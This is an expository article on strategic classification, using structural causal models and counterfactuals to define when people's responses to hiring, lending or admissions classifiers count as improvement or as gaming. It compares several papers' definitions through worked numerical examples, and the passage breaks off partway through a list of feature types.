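# Improvement and gaming under classifiers, defined with structural causal models

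## Classifiers, responses and causal graphs

A classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about people, called features, to sort them into categories such as hire or reject. Lenders, universities and employers use such rules, and people who know or guess how a rule works often change their features to get a better result. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, contrasts a college applicant who studies more with one who changes schools to get a better class rank. Both may get in, but researchers call studying improvement because it makes the applicant a better student, and changing schools gaming because it raises the rank without changing the applicant's ability.

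The terms "improvement" and "gaming" are easy to apply here but much harder in general, because they depend on what causes what. Structural causal models, sets of equations stating how each quantity depends on its causes, make it possible to define both terms exactly.

For example, an employer may want skilled staff but be unable to observe skill (Y) directly, so it gives applicants a test and records the score (Z). Practice (X) raises skill, and skill raises the score. Some applicants also hold a degree from an expensive school (S). The school does not raise skill, but degree-holders are more skilled on average because family wealth (W) pays for the degree and also helps children become skilled in other ways.

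Among applicants who simply sat the test, those with higher scores are more skilled on average. But an applicant can raise their score either by practising for a month, which also makes them more skilled, or by getting the questions in advance, which doesn't. The employer sees the same score in both cases.

The applicant is an *agent*, a person being classified. The employer is the *decision-maker*, who designs and deploys the classifier. Skill is the *outcome*, the true quality that the classifier is meant to predict. A *response* is any change an agent makes to their features because of the classifier.

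### The 2016 model of strategic classification

The standard mathematical account of responses comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which later authors cite as 2016. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still starts from the same definition. *Strategic Classification* opens with the example of the number of books in the parents' household, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. An admissions office could use that number to predict success, but once parents learned of this and filled their attics with unread books, the number would no longer be a good predictor.

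The model is a game with two moves. First the decision-maker publishes a classifier $f$, which gives every possible set of features the label +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Then an agent with features $v$ picks new features $\Delta(v)$. A *cost function* $c(v, v')$ gives the price to the agent of each possible change, and the agent weighs the label against that price:

$$\Delta(v) = \operatorname{argmax}_{v'} \; f(v') - c(v, v')$$

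An agent gains 2 when its classification changes from −1 to +1. So if staying at $v$ has zero cost, the agent moves only if the classifier rejects it at $v$ and it can reach some accepted set of features at a cost below 2. An indifferent agent stays.

Suppose the employer accepts scores of 3 or more, and each extra point costs an applicant 0.8. An applicant with a score of 2 raises it to 3 at a cost of 0.8 and is accepted. For an applicant with a score of 0.5, reaching 3 would cost exactly 2, which is all that acceptance is worth, so they leave their score as it is. Everyone who started above 0.5 ends up accepted.

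The decision-maker can anticipate this. If the employer wants only people whose original score was above 3, it should publish a bar of 5.5, because gaining 2.5 points costs exactly 2 and only applicants who started above 3 will find it worthwhile to reach the bar. Hardt and colleagues' main algorithm works essentially this way, and estimates the right bar from labelled examples. It covers *separable* costs, where the cost of a change is the cost of the end point minus the cost of the starting point. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra books cost. For such costs, the algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

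The raised threshold is accurate, but an applicant who started at 3.5 was already qualified and now has to spend 1.6 to get in. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) note in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that classifiers built to resist gaming can be too conservative and impose social costs like this one, because the methods used to build them typically do not distinguish gaming from improvement.

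The model also makes the strong assumption that the decision-maker knows the cost function. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) describes this as a key assumption of most work in the field.

The distinction between improvement and gaming depends most on how the model measures accuracy. The decision-maker's payoff is the probability that $h(v) = f(\Delta(v))$, where $h$ gives the true label. The classifier $f$ uses the new features, but $h$ uses the original ones. The outcome therefore stays fixed whatever the agent does, and every response that changes the classifier's label from reject to accept counts as gaming, as Podimata observes. This is sensible for unread books but wrong for an applicant who improved by practising.

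Applying $h$ to the new features instead would count practice as improvement, but it would also count buying books. Miller and colleagues point out that a function from features to true quality, read causally, is the strongest possible causal model, in which the features cause the outcome with no noise. Under that reading, buying fifty books would make a family's child abler. A single function $h$ doesn't represent the difference between features that cause the outcome and features that are only correlated with it.

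### Structural causal models and their graphs

A *structural causal model* has one equation per variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For practice, skill and score, the equations are

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = Y + U_Z$$

where $U_X$, $U_Y$ and $U_Z$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Miller and colleagues use exactly this system in one of their examples. Zero is the average on every scale, so an applicant with $X = 1$ has practised one unit more than average. $U_Y$ covers aptitude and whatever else shapes skill apart from practice, and $U_Z$ covers luck on the day and the imprecision of the test.

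Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, reads each equation as a natural process that assigns a value to the variable on the left, so the equals sign works in one direction only. Rearranging the last equation gives $Y = Z - U_Z$, which holds for every applicant who simply sat the test, but it does not imply that raising an applicant's score would raise their skill.

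The *causal graph* is the diagram of the model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here it is X → Y → Z. Bringing in the degree and family means takes two more equations, $W = U_W$ and $S = W + U_S$, plus a $W$ term in the equation for skill, and adds the piece S ← W → Y to the graph. (When the model leaves $W$ out, as the three equations above do, its contribution to skill is simply part of $U_Y$.)

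Each feature then has a position relative to the outcome:

- An *ancestor* of the outcome is a variable from which a directed path of arrows leads to it. Practice and family means are ancestors of skill. The path may have several steps, so if a scholarship paid for practice time, the scholarship would be an ancestor too.
- A *descendant* is a variable to which a directed path leads from the outcome. The test score is a descendant of skill, and since the employer uses it to predict skill, it is also a *proxy*.
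- A *spurious feature* correlates with the outcome through a shared cause and is neither its ancestor nor its descendant. The degree is one.

All of these features help to predict skill, but correlation alone does not show where a feature sits in the causal graph. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributors may be more skilled because contributing makes people better engineers, or because better engineers contribute more. An applicant who starts contributing because of the classifier becomes more skilled by doing so only if the arrow runs from contributions to skill.

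An *intervention* changes one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. The most common version replaces the equation with a constant, as in $X := 1$, which removes every arrow into the variable from the graph. Another version adds an amount to the variable, which still responds to its causes. In both versions, the intervention can change the values of variables downstream but not upstream.

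Intervening on the test score can give a very different result from observing it. In the three-equation model, applicants who score one point higher have on average two-thirds of a point more skill, so the score predicts skill well. But if someone sets every applicant's score to 3, average skill remains 0, because no arrow leads from score to skill. Likewise, handing out degrees would not change anyone's skill, however well degrees predicted it beforehand.

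### What would have happened to one applicant

To judge a response, a decision-maker needs to know how it affected the person who made it. This requires a *counterfactual*, which is the value a variable would have had for the same individual under an intervention, given what was observed. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes three steps for computing one: abduction, action and prediction.

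An applicant has practiced an average amount ($x = 0$) and has a good score ($z = 2$). The employer's threshold is 3, so she is one point short.

We can infer the noise by substituting the equations into each other, which gives $Z = X + U_Y + U_Z$. For this applicant, $U_Y + U_Z = 2$. The two noise terms have the same distribution and the data don't favour either, so each has an expected value of 1. Her expected skill is therefore $0 + 1 = 1$, meaning we expect half of her surplus score to come from real ability and half from luck.

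An **intervention** replaces one equation. The new equation is $X := 1$ if she practises more, or $Z := 3$ if she raises the score directly, for example by getting the questions in advance.

**Recomputing** means running the changed model with the noise inferred in the first step. With $X := 1$, expected skill is $1 + 1 = 2$, and her score becomes $1 + 2 = 3$. Setting $Z := 3$ does not change the equation for skill, so expected skill stays at 1.

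Either way she has a score of 3 and gets the job. The table also shows the employer's prediction of skill, assuming he bases it on both practice and score and fitted his rule on applicants who had not responded to any classifier. In this model that rule is the average of the two, $(x + z)/2$.

| | Practice | Score | Expected skill | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
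| Practice set to 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Score set to 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The prediction goes up in both cases. It is still right after practice but half a point too high after the leaked questions.

The 1.5 in the last row is the correct estimate for a different applicant, one with average practice who earned a score of 3 unaided. Learning that a score is 3 is different from making it 3, and Pearl illustrates the same distinction with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". We judge the first sentence by keeping the death as a known fact and revising our beliefs about its cause, and the second by imagining history with one thing changed, in which Kennedy may not have been killed.

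This machinery is necessary because population averages, which an experiment can supply, don't show how much practice would help our applicant. If we set $X := 1$ for everyone, average skill is $1 + 0 = 1$. Her expected skill was already 1 before she did anything, so comparing her with that average would suggest that practice does nothing for her, when it takes her from 1 to 2. The average value of $U_Y$ in the population is 0, and her score is evidence that hers is higher.

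Restricting the comparison to people with her score doesn't help either. Among applicants with $X := 1$ who then score 2, expected skill is 1.5. They are a less able group, because they needed more practice to reach the score that she reached without it. Pearl's 2017 note describes the same problem with education, skill and salary. Salary in his example depends only on skill, so comparing people with the same skill shows no effect of education. More education would still have changed those people's pay, because it would have changed their skill.

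Pearl shows that when all the equations are linear, the counterfactual can be calculated directly as the current best estimate plus the effect per unit times the size of the change. For practice this gives $1 + 1 \times (1 - 0) = 2$, and for the score, whose effect on skill is zero, $1 + 0 \times (3 - 2) = 1$. The effect per unit is the same for every individual in a linear model, so an experiment on the population can determine how much each person gains, but not where each person ends up.

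That convenience goes away when people respond differently to the same change. Suppose practice amplifies bad habits as well as good ones, so that $Y = (1 + X)\,U_Y$. Average skill is then 0 whether everybody practises or nobody does, so an experiment would find no average effect. But practice still raises our applicant's expected skill from 1 to 2, and it lowers the expected skill of another applicant, with $x = 0$ and $z = -2$, from −1 to −2.

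Counterfactuals are this precise only under assumptions that population data can't fully check. The standard method assumes that background conditions are the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains. The applicant who practises more therefore keeps the same aptitude and the same luck on the day of the test, so her score is exactly 3. The answers also depend on the details of the noise, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns. If the test were less precise, with a variance of 3 for $U_Z$ instead of 1, only a quarter of her surplus score would count as ability. In the linear model, her expected skill would be 0.5 before practice and 1.5 after it, which is still a gain of 1. In the amplifying model, the gain would drop to 0.5.

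## Improvement as the effect of a response on the outcome

The counterfactual calculation for the applicant who was one point short gives the effect of one change on one person. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) used the same kind of calculation to judge a whole classifier in *Strategic Adaptation to Classifiers*, an early draft of their 2020 paper. They compute how each person's response to the classifier affects that person's outcome, then average over everybody. If the average is positive, the classifier "incentivizes improvement". Under this *effect-based definition*, a response counts as improvement if it raises the outcome, whichever feature the agent changed.

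### Computing the effect of a classifier

Agents respond much as they do in the 2016 model. The labels are now 1 (accept) and 0 (reject), so acceptance is worth 1 instead of 2. An agent with features $v$ chooses an action $a$, which is the amount to add to each feature:

$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{a} \; f(v + a) - c(a; v), \qquad \Delta(v) = v + a^*$$

The list $v$ can include features the decision-maker never sees, such as practice, so even a classifier that uses only the test score may lead people to practise.

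Most agents change only some of their features. The set of changed features is $A = \{i : \Delta(v)_i \neq v_i\}$. The outcome after the response is the counterfactual $Y_{V_A := \Delta(v)_A}$, where an intervention sets the features in $A$ to their new values and the model's equations determine everything else.

The intervention covers only $A$ because fixing the other features as well could hide an improvement. Suppose a scholarship pays for practice time, and an applicant gets one because the employer gives credit for it. If we intervene on the scholarship alone, her practice increases, and so does her skill. If we instead fixed every feature at the value in her new list, her practice would stay at its old level, and the scholarship would appear to have no effect on her skill.

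The measure of the classifier is the average outcome after responses minus the average before:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{V_A := \Delta(V)_A}\right] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

For example, suppose the employer accepts scores of 3 or more, a unit of practice costs 1, and nobody can change the score directly. Applicants know that each unit of practice adds a point to their score. Anyone less than a point short will practise just enough to pass. In the three-equation model of practice, skill and score, about 8% of applicants are in this position. They are 0.57 points short on average, so $I(f)$ is about 0.05.

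Now suppose the questions leak, and getting them takes less effort than practising. The threshold and the causal graph stay the same, and more applicants pass, but $I(f)$ falls to 0. Miller and colleagues stress that whether a classifier leads to improvement or gaming depends on the model of how agents behave as well as on the causal model.

### Exposure to a classifier as a treatment

Miller and colleagues interpret $I(f)$ as a treatment effect, the quantity that a medical trial estimates. Each person has two potential outcomes, one without the classifier and one after responding to it, and $I(f)$ is the average difference between them. The treatment is exposure to the classifier, so the average includes people who ignore it, with an effect of zero, much as a trial can include patients who never take the drug they are given.

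The effect of exposure can differ a lot from the effect of the action itself. In the model where practice amplifies bad habits as well as good ones, with $Y = (1 + X)\,U_Y$, making everybody practise does not change average skill. But suppose applicants practise only if they can expect a higher score from it. Those who practise can then also expect higher skill, because practice affects the score only through skill, so $I(f)$ is positive.

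The "before" in the formula is a world in which nobody responds to $f$. An employer's records may not describe that world, since past applicants were probably responding to an older test. An estimate that takes its baseline from those records measures the change in outcomes from the old test to the new one.

There is also a version for an individual, which compares averages among people with the same initial features:

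$$I(f; v) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{V_A := \Delta(v)_A} \mid V = v\right] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid V = v]$$

Miller and colleagues write this as $I(f; x)$, where $x$ is the whole list of features and not just practice. This quantity still averages over everything the features don't reveal. They do this deliberately, because the noise terms can include things like the state of the economy, which aren't properly part of the individual.

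The 2019 draft subtracts a baseline of $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, the population average, even when the definition is applied to one person. Taken literally, this gives strange results. The table applies both baselines to two applicants with average practice. One is the applicant with a score of 2, and the other is a weaker applicant with a score of −2, who practises one unit to pass a threshold of −1. Average skill in the population is 0.

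| Applicant and response | Expected skill before | Expected skill after | $I(f; v)$ | Draft's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 2, practises | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Score 2, gets the questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score −2, practises | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The draft's rule counts the strong applicant's cheating as improvement, because she was above average to begin with, and counts the weak applicant's practice as gaming. This problem disappears when we average over the population. The average of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid V = v]$ is then $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, so $I(f)$ is the same with either baseline.

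### Gaming in words and in the formula

Miller and colleagues' informal and formal definitions of gaming and improvement don't match. Informally, they describe gaming as an intervention that changes the classification but not the true label, and improvement as one that changes both. Formally, a classifier with $I(f) > 0$ incentivizes improvement, and every other classifier "incentivizes gaming".

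If an employer hires everyone who applies, nobody has any reason to change anything, so $A$ is empty for every applicant and $I(f) = 0$. This classifier formally incentivizes gaming, although no one has gamed it. The same is true of a threshold so high that nobody tries to reach it.

A classifier can also make people worse. Suppose the test rewards speed, and applicants train themselves to rush, which makes them worse at the job. $I(f)$ is then negative, and the formal definition again calls this gaming. But gaming in the informal sense leaves the outcome unchanged, and here it has dropped. If anything, these applicants fit the informal description of improvement, since both their classification and their true skill have changed. Miller and colleagues obviously mean a change for the better, but their wording has no category for responses that do harm.

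Separate names for a positive effect, no effect and a negative effect would be clearer, with "gaming" kept for responses that change only the prediction. The coarser split is enough for Miller and colleagues' main theorem, which concerns whether any classifier with $I(f) > 0$ exists. It is little help to an employer who sees $I(f) \le 0$ and wants to know what went wrong, because a rule that everybody ignores needs a very different remedy from one that makes outcomes worse.

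### What the average hides

If half of the agents gain 2 and the other half lose 1, then $I(f) = 0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, so the classifier counts as incentivizing improvement even though it harmed half of the agents. Conversely, if nine agents in ten gain 1 and the tenth loses 10, then $I(f) = -0.1$, and the classifier counts as incentivizing gaming even though almost all of the agents improved.

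A similar problem arises when some applicants practise and others cheat. If one applicant in a hundred practises one unit and the other ninety-nine get the questions in advance, $I(f)$ is 0.01. Because this is above zero, the classifier incentivizes improvement by the formal definition, even though nearly everyone is gaming it in the ordinary sense.

Looking at $I(f; v)$ separately for each set of features would expose many of these cases, but not all. In the amplifying model, the applicant with average practice and a score of 2 has $I(f; v) = 1$, because one unit of practice changes her skill by $U_Y$, whose expected value given her features is 1. But $U_Y$ varies among people with these features and is negative for about 8% of them. Practice would make those people less skilled, and their features don't distinguish them from the others.

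One way to rule out harm is to maximise total improvement without lowering anyone's current qualification. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (2024) describes earlier results on this approach, which assume that both the true relationship and the decision rule are linear.

$I(f)$ also excludes the agents' cost of responding. An applicant who gains 0.1 of skill at a cost of 0.9 adds as much to $I(f)$ as one who gains it at no cost. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) does include costs, measuring a classifier's efficiency as its accuracy minus the extra effort it forces on people who were qualified anyway. But the paper assumes that no response changes anyone's qualifications, so its measure has no term for improvement.

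### The "true qualification function"

Braverman and Garg call $h$, the function that gives the true label, the "true qualification function". Read as a structural equation, $Y = h(V)$ is the strongest possible causal model, as Miller and colleagues noted, because anyone who knows $h$ knows how every possible response would affect every person's label. $I(f)$ is then $\mathbb{E}[h(\Delta(V))] - \mathbb{E}[h(V)]$, which can be computed without working out a graph or inferring noise.

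This reading doesn't fit all of the earlier work. Hardt and colleagues apply $h$ only to the original features, so their results don't need $h$ to be right about changed features. Braverman and Garg define $h$ as the probability that a person is qualified given their feature, which is a statement about correlation. In one of their examples, a student raises their score on the SAT, a US college admissions test, by taking it several times, which may not change their chance of doing well at university.

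The choice of reading can reverse the advice to a decision-maker. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, each person has a feature between 1 and 100 and is qualified if it is at least 50. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility, and each step upward subtracts 1/3. If the decision-maker accepts everyone at 50 or above, people at 48 and 49 gain by moving up to 50. Braverman and Garg count accepting them as an error, since they are still unqualified, and therefore raise the threshold to 52. Only people who started at 50 or above find it worthwhile to meet that threshold, so the classifier becomes perfectly accurate.

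If $h$ is read as a structural equation, the people who moved from 48 and 49 to 50 have become qualified. With the population spread evenly over the hundred values, the threshold of 50 gives $I(f) = 0.02$. Raising the threshold to 52, which made the classifier accurate under the earlier reading of $h$, reduces $I(f)$ to 0 because no unqualified person moves.

Miller and colleagues are still right that both cases involve causal assumptions. The claim that no response ever changes the outcome is a claim about the causal graph, because it means that nothing the agents can change affects the outcome.

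### Gain when quality is a known function

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, do use the function causally. In their model a planner, such as a college or an insurer, wants to raise the average quality of a population and can see only some of each person's features. Writing $q$ for the true quality function and $f$ for the planner's rule, their "gain" is

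$$\text{Gain}(f) = \mathbb{E}[q(\Delta(V))] - \mathbb{E}[q(V)]$$

Miller and colleagues point out that this is $I(f)$ with $Y = q(V)$. The formula for gain is simpler because the model also assumes that quality has no noise term, that the planner knows $q$, and that an agent can change any feature without affecting the others. A planner who knows $q$ already knows which features matter, because a useless one, like the number of unread books, has a weight of zero.

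Haghtalab and colleagues can then study how much improvement a rule produces, whereas Miller and colleagues' formal definition covers only whether it produces any. The difference can be large. In one of Haghtalab and colleagues' examples, quality is $(v_1 + v_2 + v_3)/\sqrt{3}$ and the planner sees only $v_2$ and $v_3$. Everyone starts with $v_1 = v_2 = 0$, while $v_3$ is spread evenly across the population, say from −10 to 10. Suppose moving one unit costs exactly what acceptance is worth, and indifferent agents move.

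Although $v_2$ and $v_3$ matter equally for quality, the planner can do much better by ignoring $v_3$ and accepting anyone with $v_2 \geq 1$ than by weighting the two equally. A threshold on their sum affects only people just below it, about 7% of the population at most, and the gain is no more than 0.03. We could think of $v_2$ as a course that nobody has taken yet. Everyone is one unit short of the threshold on $v_2$, so everyone moves, and the gain is 0.58. Both rules have $I(f) > 0$, but the gain from the threshold on $v_2$ is about twenty times as large.

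However, the better rule is useless for distinguishing between people. Nobody passes it before the response and everybody passes it afterwards, including people whose quality is still very low. $I(f)$ measures a classifier's effect on the outcome, not whether its labels are correct.

Accuracy and improvement can go together in other cases. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) compare the classifier's label with the counterfactual outcome, both after the response, so accepting a person who becomes qualified counts as a correct decision. They prove that a classifier using only causes of the outcome can achieve zero error, provided that agents will put in enough effort and the influence of unobserved causes is limited in a certain way.

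Suppose, for example, that a borrower repays if income plus an unobserved amount $u$ is at least 0, where $u$ is either −1 or 1. At incomes from −1 up to 1, the lender can't tell who will repay. If the lender requires an income of 1, and borrowers will raise their income by up to 2.5 to get a loan, everyone in that range raises their income to 1 and repays, whatever their $u$. Borrowers who start below −1.5 keep the same income. The lender rejects them, and they would have defaulted.

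### Whose outcome counts

Improvement in this sense is often good for the decision-maker, but $I(f)$ doesn't measure profit. The 2019 draft gives the example of a lender who earns 1 on every repaid loan and loses $\kappa$ on every default. If a share $p$ of the people who gain acceptance through their response repay, the lender makes an average of $p - \kappa(1 - p)$ on each of them, which is positive when $p > \kappa/(1 + \kappa)$. With $\kappa = 4$, more than 80% must repay for the lender to profit from this group. (Miller and colleagues state the condition separately for people who would have repaid anyway and people who wouldn't.)

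Suppose all the newly accepted borrowers would previously have defaulted, and half of them will now repay. The improvement is large, but the lender loses 1.5 per loan on average. If instead they were all reliable from the start and only made their files look better, $I(f)$ is 0 and the lender earns 1 on each loan.

The definition does favour the decision-maker in another way, because the decision-maker chooses the outcome. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction between gaming and improvement takes the decision-maker's point of view, and cite research on how the people being classified see it. Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) collected 8,875 tweets about "Twitter's algorithm" for *When Users Control the Algorithms* and coded 718 of them by theme. About 17% of the coded tweets involved attempts to control the algorithm.

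Burrell and colleagues argue that such control can be legitimate whether or not it counts as gaming. Someone who pays off debt to get a better credit score controls the score without gaming it. On Twitter, one user suggested writing "kale" instead of "kill", because the platform's software was suspending people for using "kill" sarcastically. This substitution changes the prediction but not the tweet's true content, so it is gaming in the informal sense, but the original prediction was wrong. Burrell and colleagues don't defend every kind of control, because they also found users who reported other people's tweets to get those people suspended.

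The same can happen in hiring. A highly skilled applicant who had bad luck on the test might get the questions before a second attempt. Her skill doesn't change, so her $I(f; v)$ is 0, as it would be for an unskilled applicant who did the same. But the employer now reaches the right decision about her. We may still object that what she did was dishonest or unfair to other applicants, but $I(f; v)$ doesn't measure either.

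A positive $I(f)$ also doesn't have to be good for the agents. If a lender chose the interest a customer pays as the outcome, rather than whether the customer repays, then a rule that led people to carry larger debts would incentivize improvement.

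## Sorting features by their place in the graph

A decision-maker needs both the graph and the equations of the causal model to compute $I(f)$, the average effect of people's responses on the outcome. Many researchers use a simpler test that needs only the graph. Under this *position-based definition*, a response is improvement if it changes an ancestor of the outcome, and gaming if it changes only other features. Practising is improvement because practice is an ancestor of skill. Getting the questions in advance and buying a degree are both gaming, because the score is a descendant of skill and the degree is a spurious feature.

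*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer who sets premiums using a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect the chance of a claim. Installing safety features lowers both the premium and the risk, while choosing a different colour lowers only the premium.

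"Changes" here refers to the features an agent acts on, not to those that shift as a result. Practising also raises an applicant's score, but she intervened only on practice. If she also gets the questions, her response still counts as improvement because it includes a change to an ancestor.

For a change to a feature to count as improvement, the feature must cause the outcome, but descriptions of the definition are often looser. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, summarise earlier work as separating changes to features that are "causally related" to the outcome from changes to features that are not. Taken literally, that would count raising a test score with leaked questions as improvement, since skill causes the score.

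Counting only direct causes would be too narrow because it would leave out the scholarship that pays for practice time. Whether a cause is direct also depends on how detailed the model is. If we add a variable between practice and skill for the techniques an applicant has learned, practice may no longer be a direct cause of skill, but it is still an ancestor.

### Changing a non-ancestor never changes the outcome

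Half of the definition depends on a fact we can prove from the equations alone. We assume that agents can't set the outcome directly and that the graph has no cycles.

1. The model computes the outcome from its direct causes and a noise term, $Y = g_Y(\text{direct causes}, U_Y)$.
2. Replace each direct cause with its own equation, then do the same for the causes of those causes. Since there are no cycles, this stops once only noise terms are left. The result is $Y = G(U_Y, U_{\text{anc}})$, where $U_{\text{anc}}$ stands for the noise terms of the ancestors.
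3. Now let an agent intervene on a set of features that contains no ancestor of $Y$. None of the equations used so far belongs to those features, so $G$ stays the same.
4. A counterfactual keeps the individual's noise terms as they were. With the same $G$ and the same noise, $Y$ has the same value as before.

In the hiring example with family means included, skill is $Y = X + W + U_Y = U_X + U_W + U_Y$. This derivation doesn't use the equations for the score or the degree, so an applicant can set either to any value without affecting her skill.

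Miller and colleagues use a weaker form of this fact in one of their proofs, that no intervention on a non-ancestor changes the average outcome. The argument above shows that the outcome stays the same for each individual, which is stronger because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. It doesn't assume linear equations or independent noise terms, but it does assume that the graph is correct. If the expensive school teaches something useful, the graph is missing an arrow and the proof doesn't apply to the degree.

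### Changing an ancestor may not help

Miller and colleagues write that only changes to causal variables "can lead to improvement". The word "can" matters because there are several ways that changing an ancestor of the outcome can fail to raise it.

**Two paths can cancel.** Suppose practice also costs applicants rest ($R$), and tired applicants are less skilled:

$$R = -X + U_R, \qquad Y = X + R + U_Y$$

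Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = U_R + U_Y$, and practice has dropped out. Each extra unit adds 1 to skill directly and takes away 1 through lost rest, so nobody gains anything, even though practice is a direct cause of skill. (An applicant who practises more and also keeps her rest at its old level does gain 1.)

Exact cancellation is a coincidence, and researchers often exclude it by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. This example violates faithfulness because practice and skill are independent despite the arrow between them. But faithfulness still allows effects to nearly cancel. If lost rest took away 0.95 instead of 1, practice would have a net effect of 0.05, which might be too small for the employer to care about.

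**The effect can average out to zero.** Miller and colleagues give the example $Y = \varepsilon X$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X$ and has mean zero. $X$ could be time spent on a training method that suits half of the applicants ($\varepsilon = 1$) and confuses the other half ($\varepsilon = -1$). Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes an applicant's skill by $\varepsilon(x' - x)$, which averages to zero among applicants who started at $x$. Individual outcomes do change, unlike in the example with lost rest. Faithfulness doesn't exclude this case, because $X$ and $Y$ are still dependent. The more time people spend on the method, the further apart their skills are. The average effect is zero only if the choice of $x'$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. If only the applicants who suited the method continued with it, average skill would rise, as in the model where practice amplifies bad habits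 as well as good ones.

**Changing an ancestor can make the outcome worse.** Suppose the employer takes a high score after little practice as a sign of talent, and marks applicants down for practising. An applicant who responds by cutting her practice by one unit loses one unit of skill. Sorting by position still counts this as improvement, because practice is an ancestor of skill.

**The effect can run out.** Suppose only the first two units of practice help, so that $Y = \min(X, 2) + U_Y$. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds 1 to skill, going from 1.5 to 3 adds 0.5, and going from 2 to 3 adds nothing. If the employer fits a straight line to the data, the third unit will still raise the predicted skill. No way of sorting features can capture these differences, because the feature is the same each time and only the starting point and the amount of change differ.

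A feature must therefore be an ancestor of the outcome to affect it, but an ancestor may have no effect. If the graph is right, any response that counts as gaming under the position-based definition has no effect on the outcome. For a response that counts as improvement, we still need to know the sign and size of the effect, which the graph doesn't contain.

Miller and colleagues prove a partial converse. If each variable is a function of its direct causes plus a noise term, and faithfulness holds, then *some* change to a direct cause raises the average outcome. When there is a single cause, so that $Y = g(X) + U_Y$, and $g$ isn't constant, moving everybody to the value of $X$ where $g$ is highest raises the average outcome. In the example where practice stops helping after two units, this could mean moving everybody to two units. The two definitions agree completely in the narrower case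 where the model is linear, the total effect of each ancestor is positive, and agents only increase their features.

Kühne and colleagues point out that if a predictor uses only the direct causes of the outcome, agents can't game it by changing descendants, because those changes don't affect the prediction. The examples above also become much less of a problem if the predictor is the exact average outcome given *all* the direct causes and no hidden cause interferes. Where practice stops helping after two units, the prediction is $\min(x, 2)$, so a third unit doesn't raise it. Where lost rest cancels the benefit of practice, the prediction is $x + r$, which doesn't change. For $Y = \varepsilon X$, the prediction is zero for everyone, so nobody has a reason to respond. In the example where an applicant cuts her practice, she only lowers her own prediction.

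This protection reduces accuracy. In the three-equation model, ignoring the score doubles the average squared error, from 0.5 to 1, among applicants who haven't changed their behavior in response to a classifier.

### The graphs behind the gaming and improvement models

Earlier models of strategic behaviour rarely include a causal graph, but their assumptions imply one. In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) work out the graphs for two of these models.

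The first is the 2016 model of strategic classification, in which every response is gaming. Yan and colleagues state that this requires a graph in which no feature is an ancestor of the outcome. Features may be descendants of the outcome, or they may share a cause with it if agents cannot change that cause, a condition Yan and colleagues express by giving the change an infinite cost. In the hiring example, the employer would use the score and the degree, and no applicant could change their practice or their family's wealth.

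This is slightly too strong as a *necessary* condition. A feature like age can be an ancestor of the outcome, but nobody can change their age to affect it. Changing an ancestor can also leave the outcome fixed if the effects cancel, as when lost rest offsets the benefit of practice. But if no *changeable* feature is an ancestor, no response can change the outcome.

In the second model, by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, an agent chooses how to spend effort. Effort determines both the features the decision-maker sees and the outcome, which has no noise term. As Yan and colleagues represent it, changing the observed features directly has an infinite cost, so the agent can get a better score only by acting on their causes. In the employer's case, applicants could practise but couldn't get hold of the questions.

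Apart from the noise terms, both models fit the same hiring graph. In the gaming model, agents can't directly change practice or family wealth, while in the improvement model they can't directly change the score or the degree. The models therefore differ mostly in what agents can change, and an employer can't choose between them by studying which features cause skill.

The improvement model also depends on what counts as effort. Miller and colleagues note that such work assumes the evaluator knows which forms of effort lead to improvement. If effort included memorising leaked answers, effort as a single variable would still be an ancestor of skill, even though the memorising would not affect skill. The model rules out gaming only if every available form of effort affects the outcome.

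According to Yan and colleagues, most later research assumes a known graph that contains only the outcome and its direct causes. Under the position-based definition, nothing in such a graph counts as gaming. Yan and colleagues prove that predicting the outcome from its direct causes is best there for both accuracy and improvement, because an agent who raises that prediction raises the outcome by the same amount, and the only remaining error is the outcome's own noise.

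They object that this leaves out some of the features that matter most in practice. In PhD admissions, for example, recommendation letters and earlier papers are among the most important evidence of research ability, and both are descendants of it in the causal graph.

### Improvable, manipulable and immutable features

Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, don't use a graph at all. They sort features into three classes:

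- *Immutable* features, such as age, which nobody can change.
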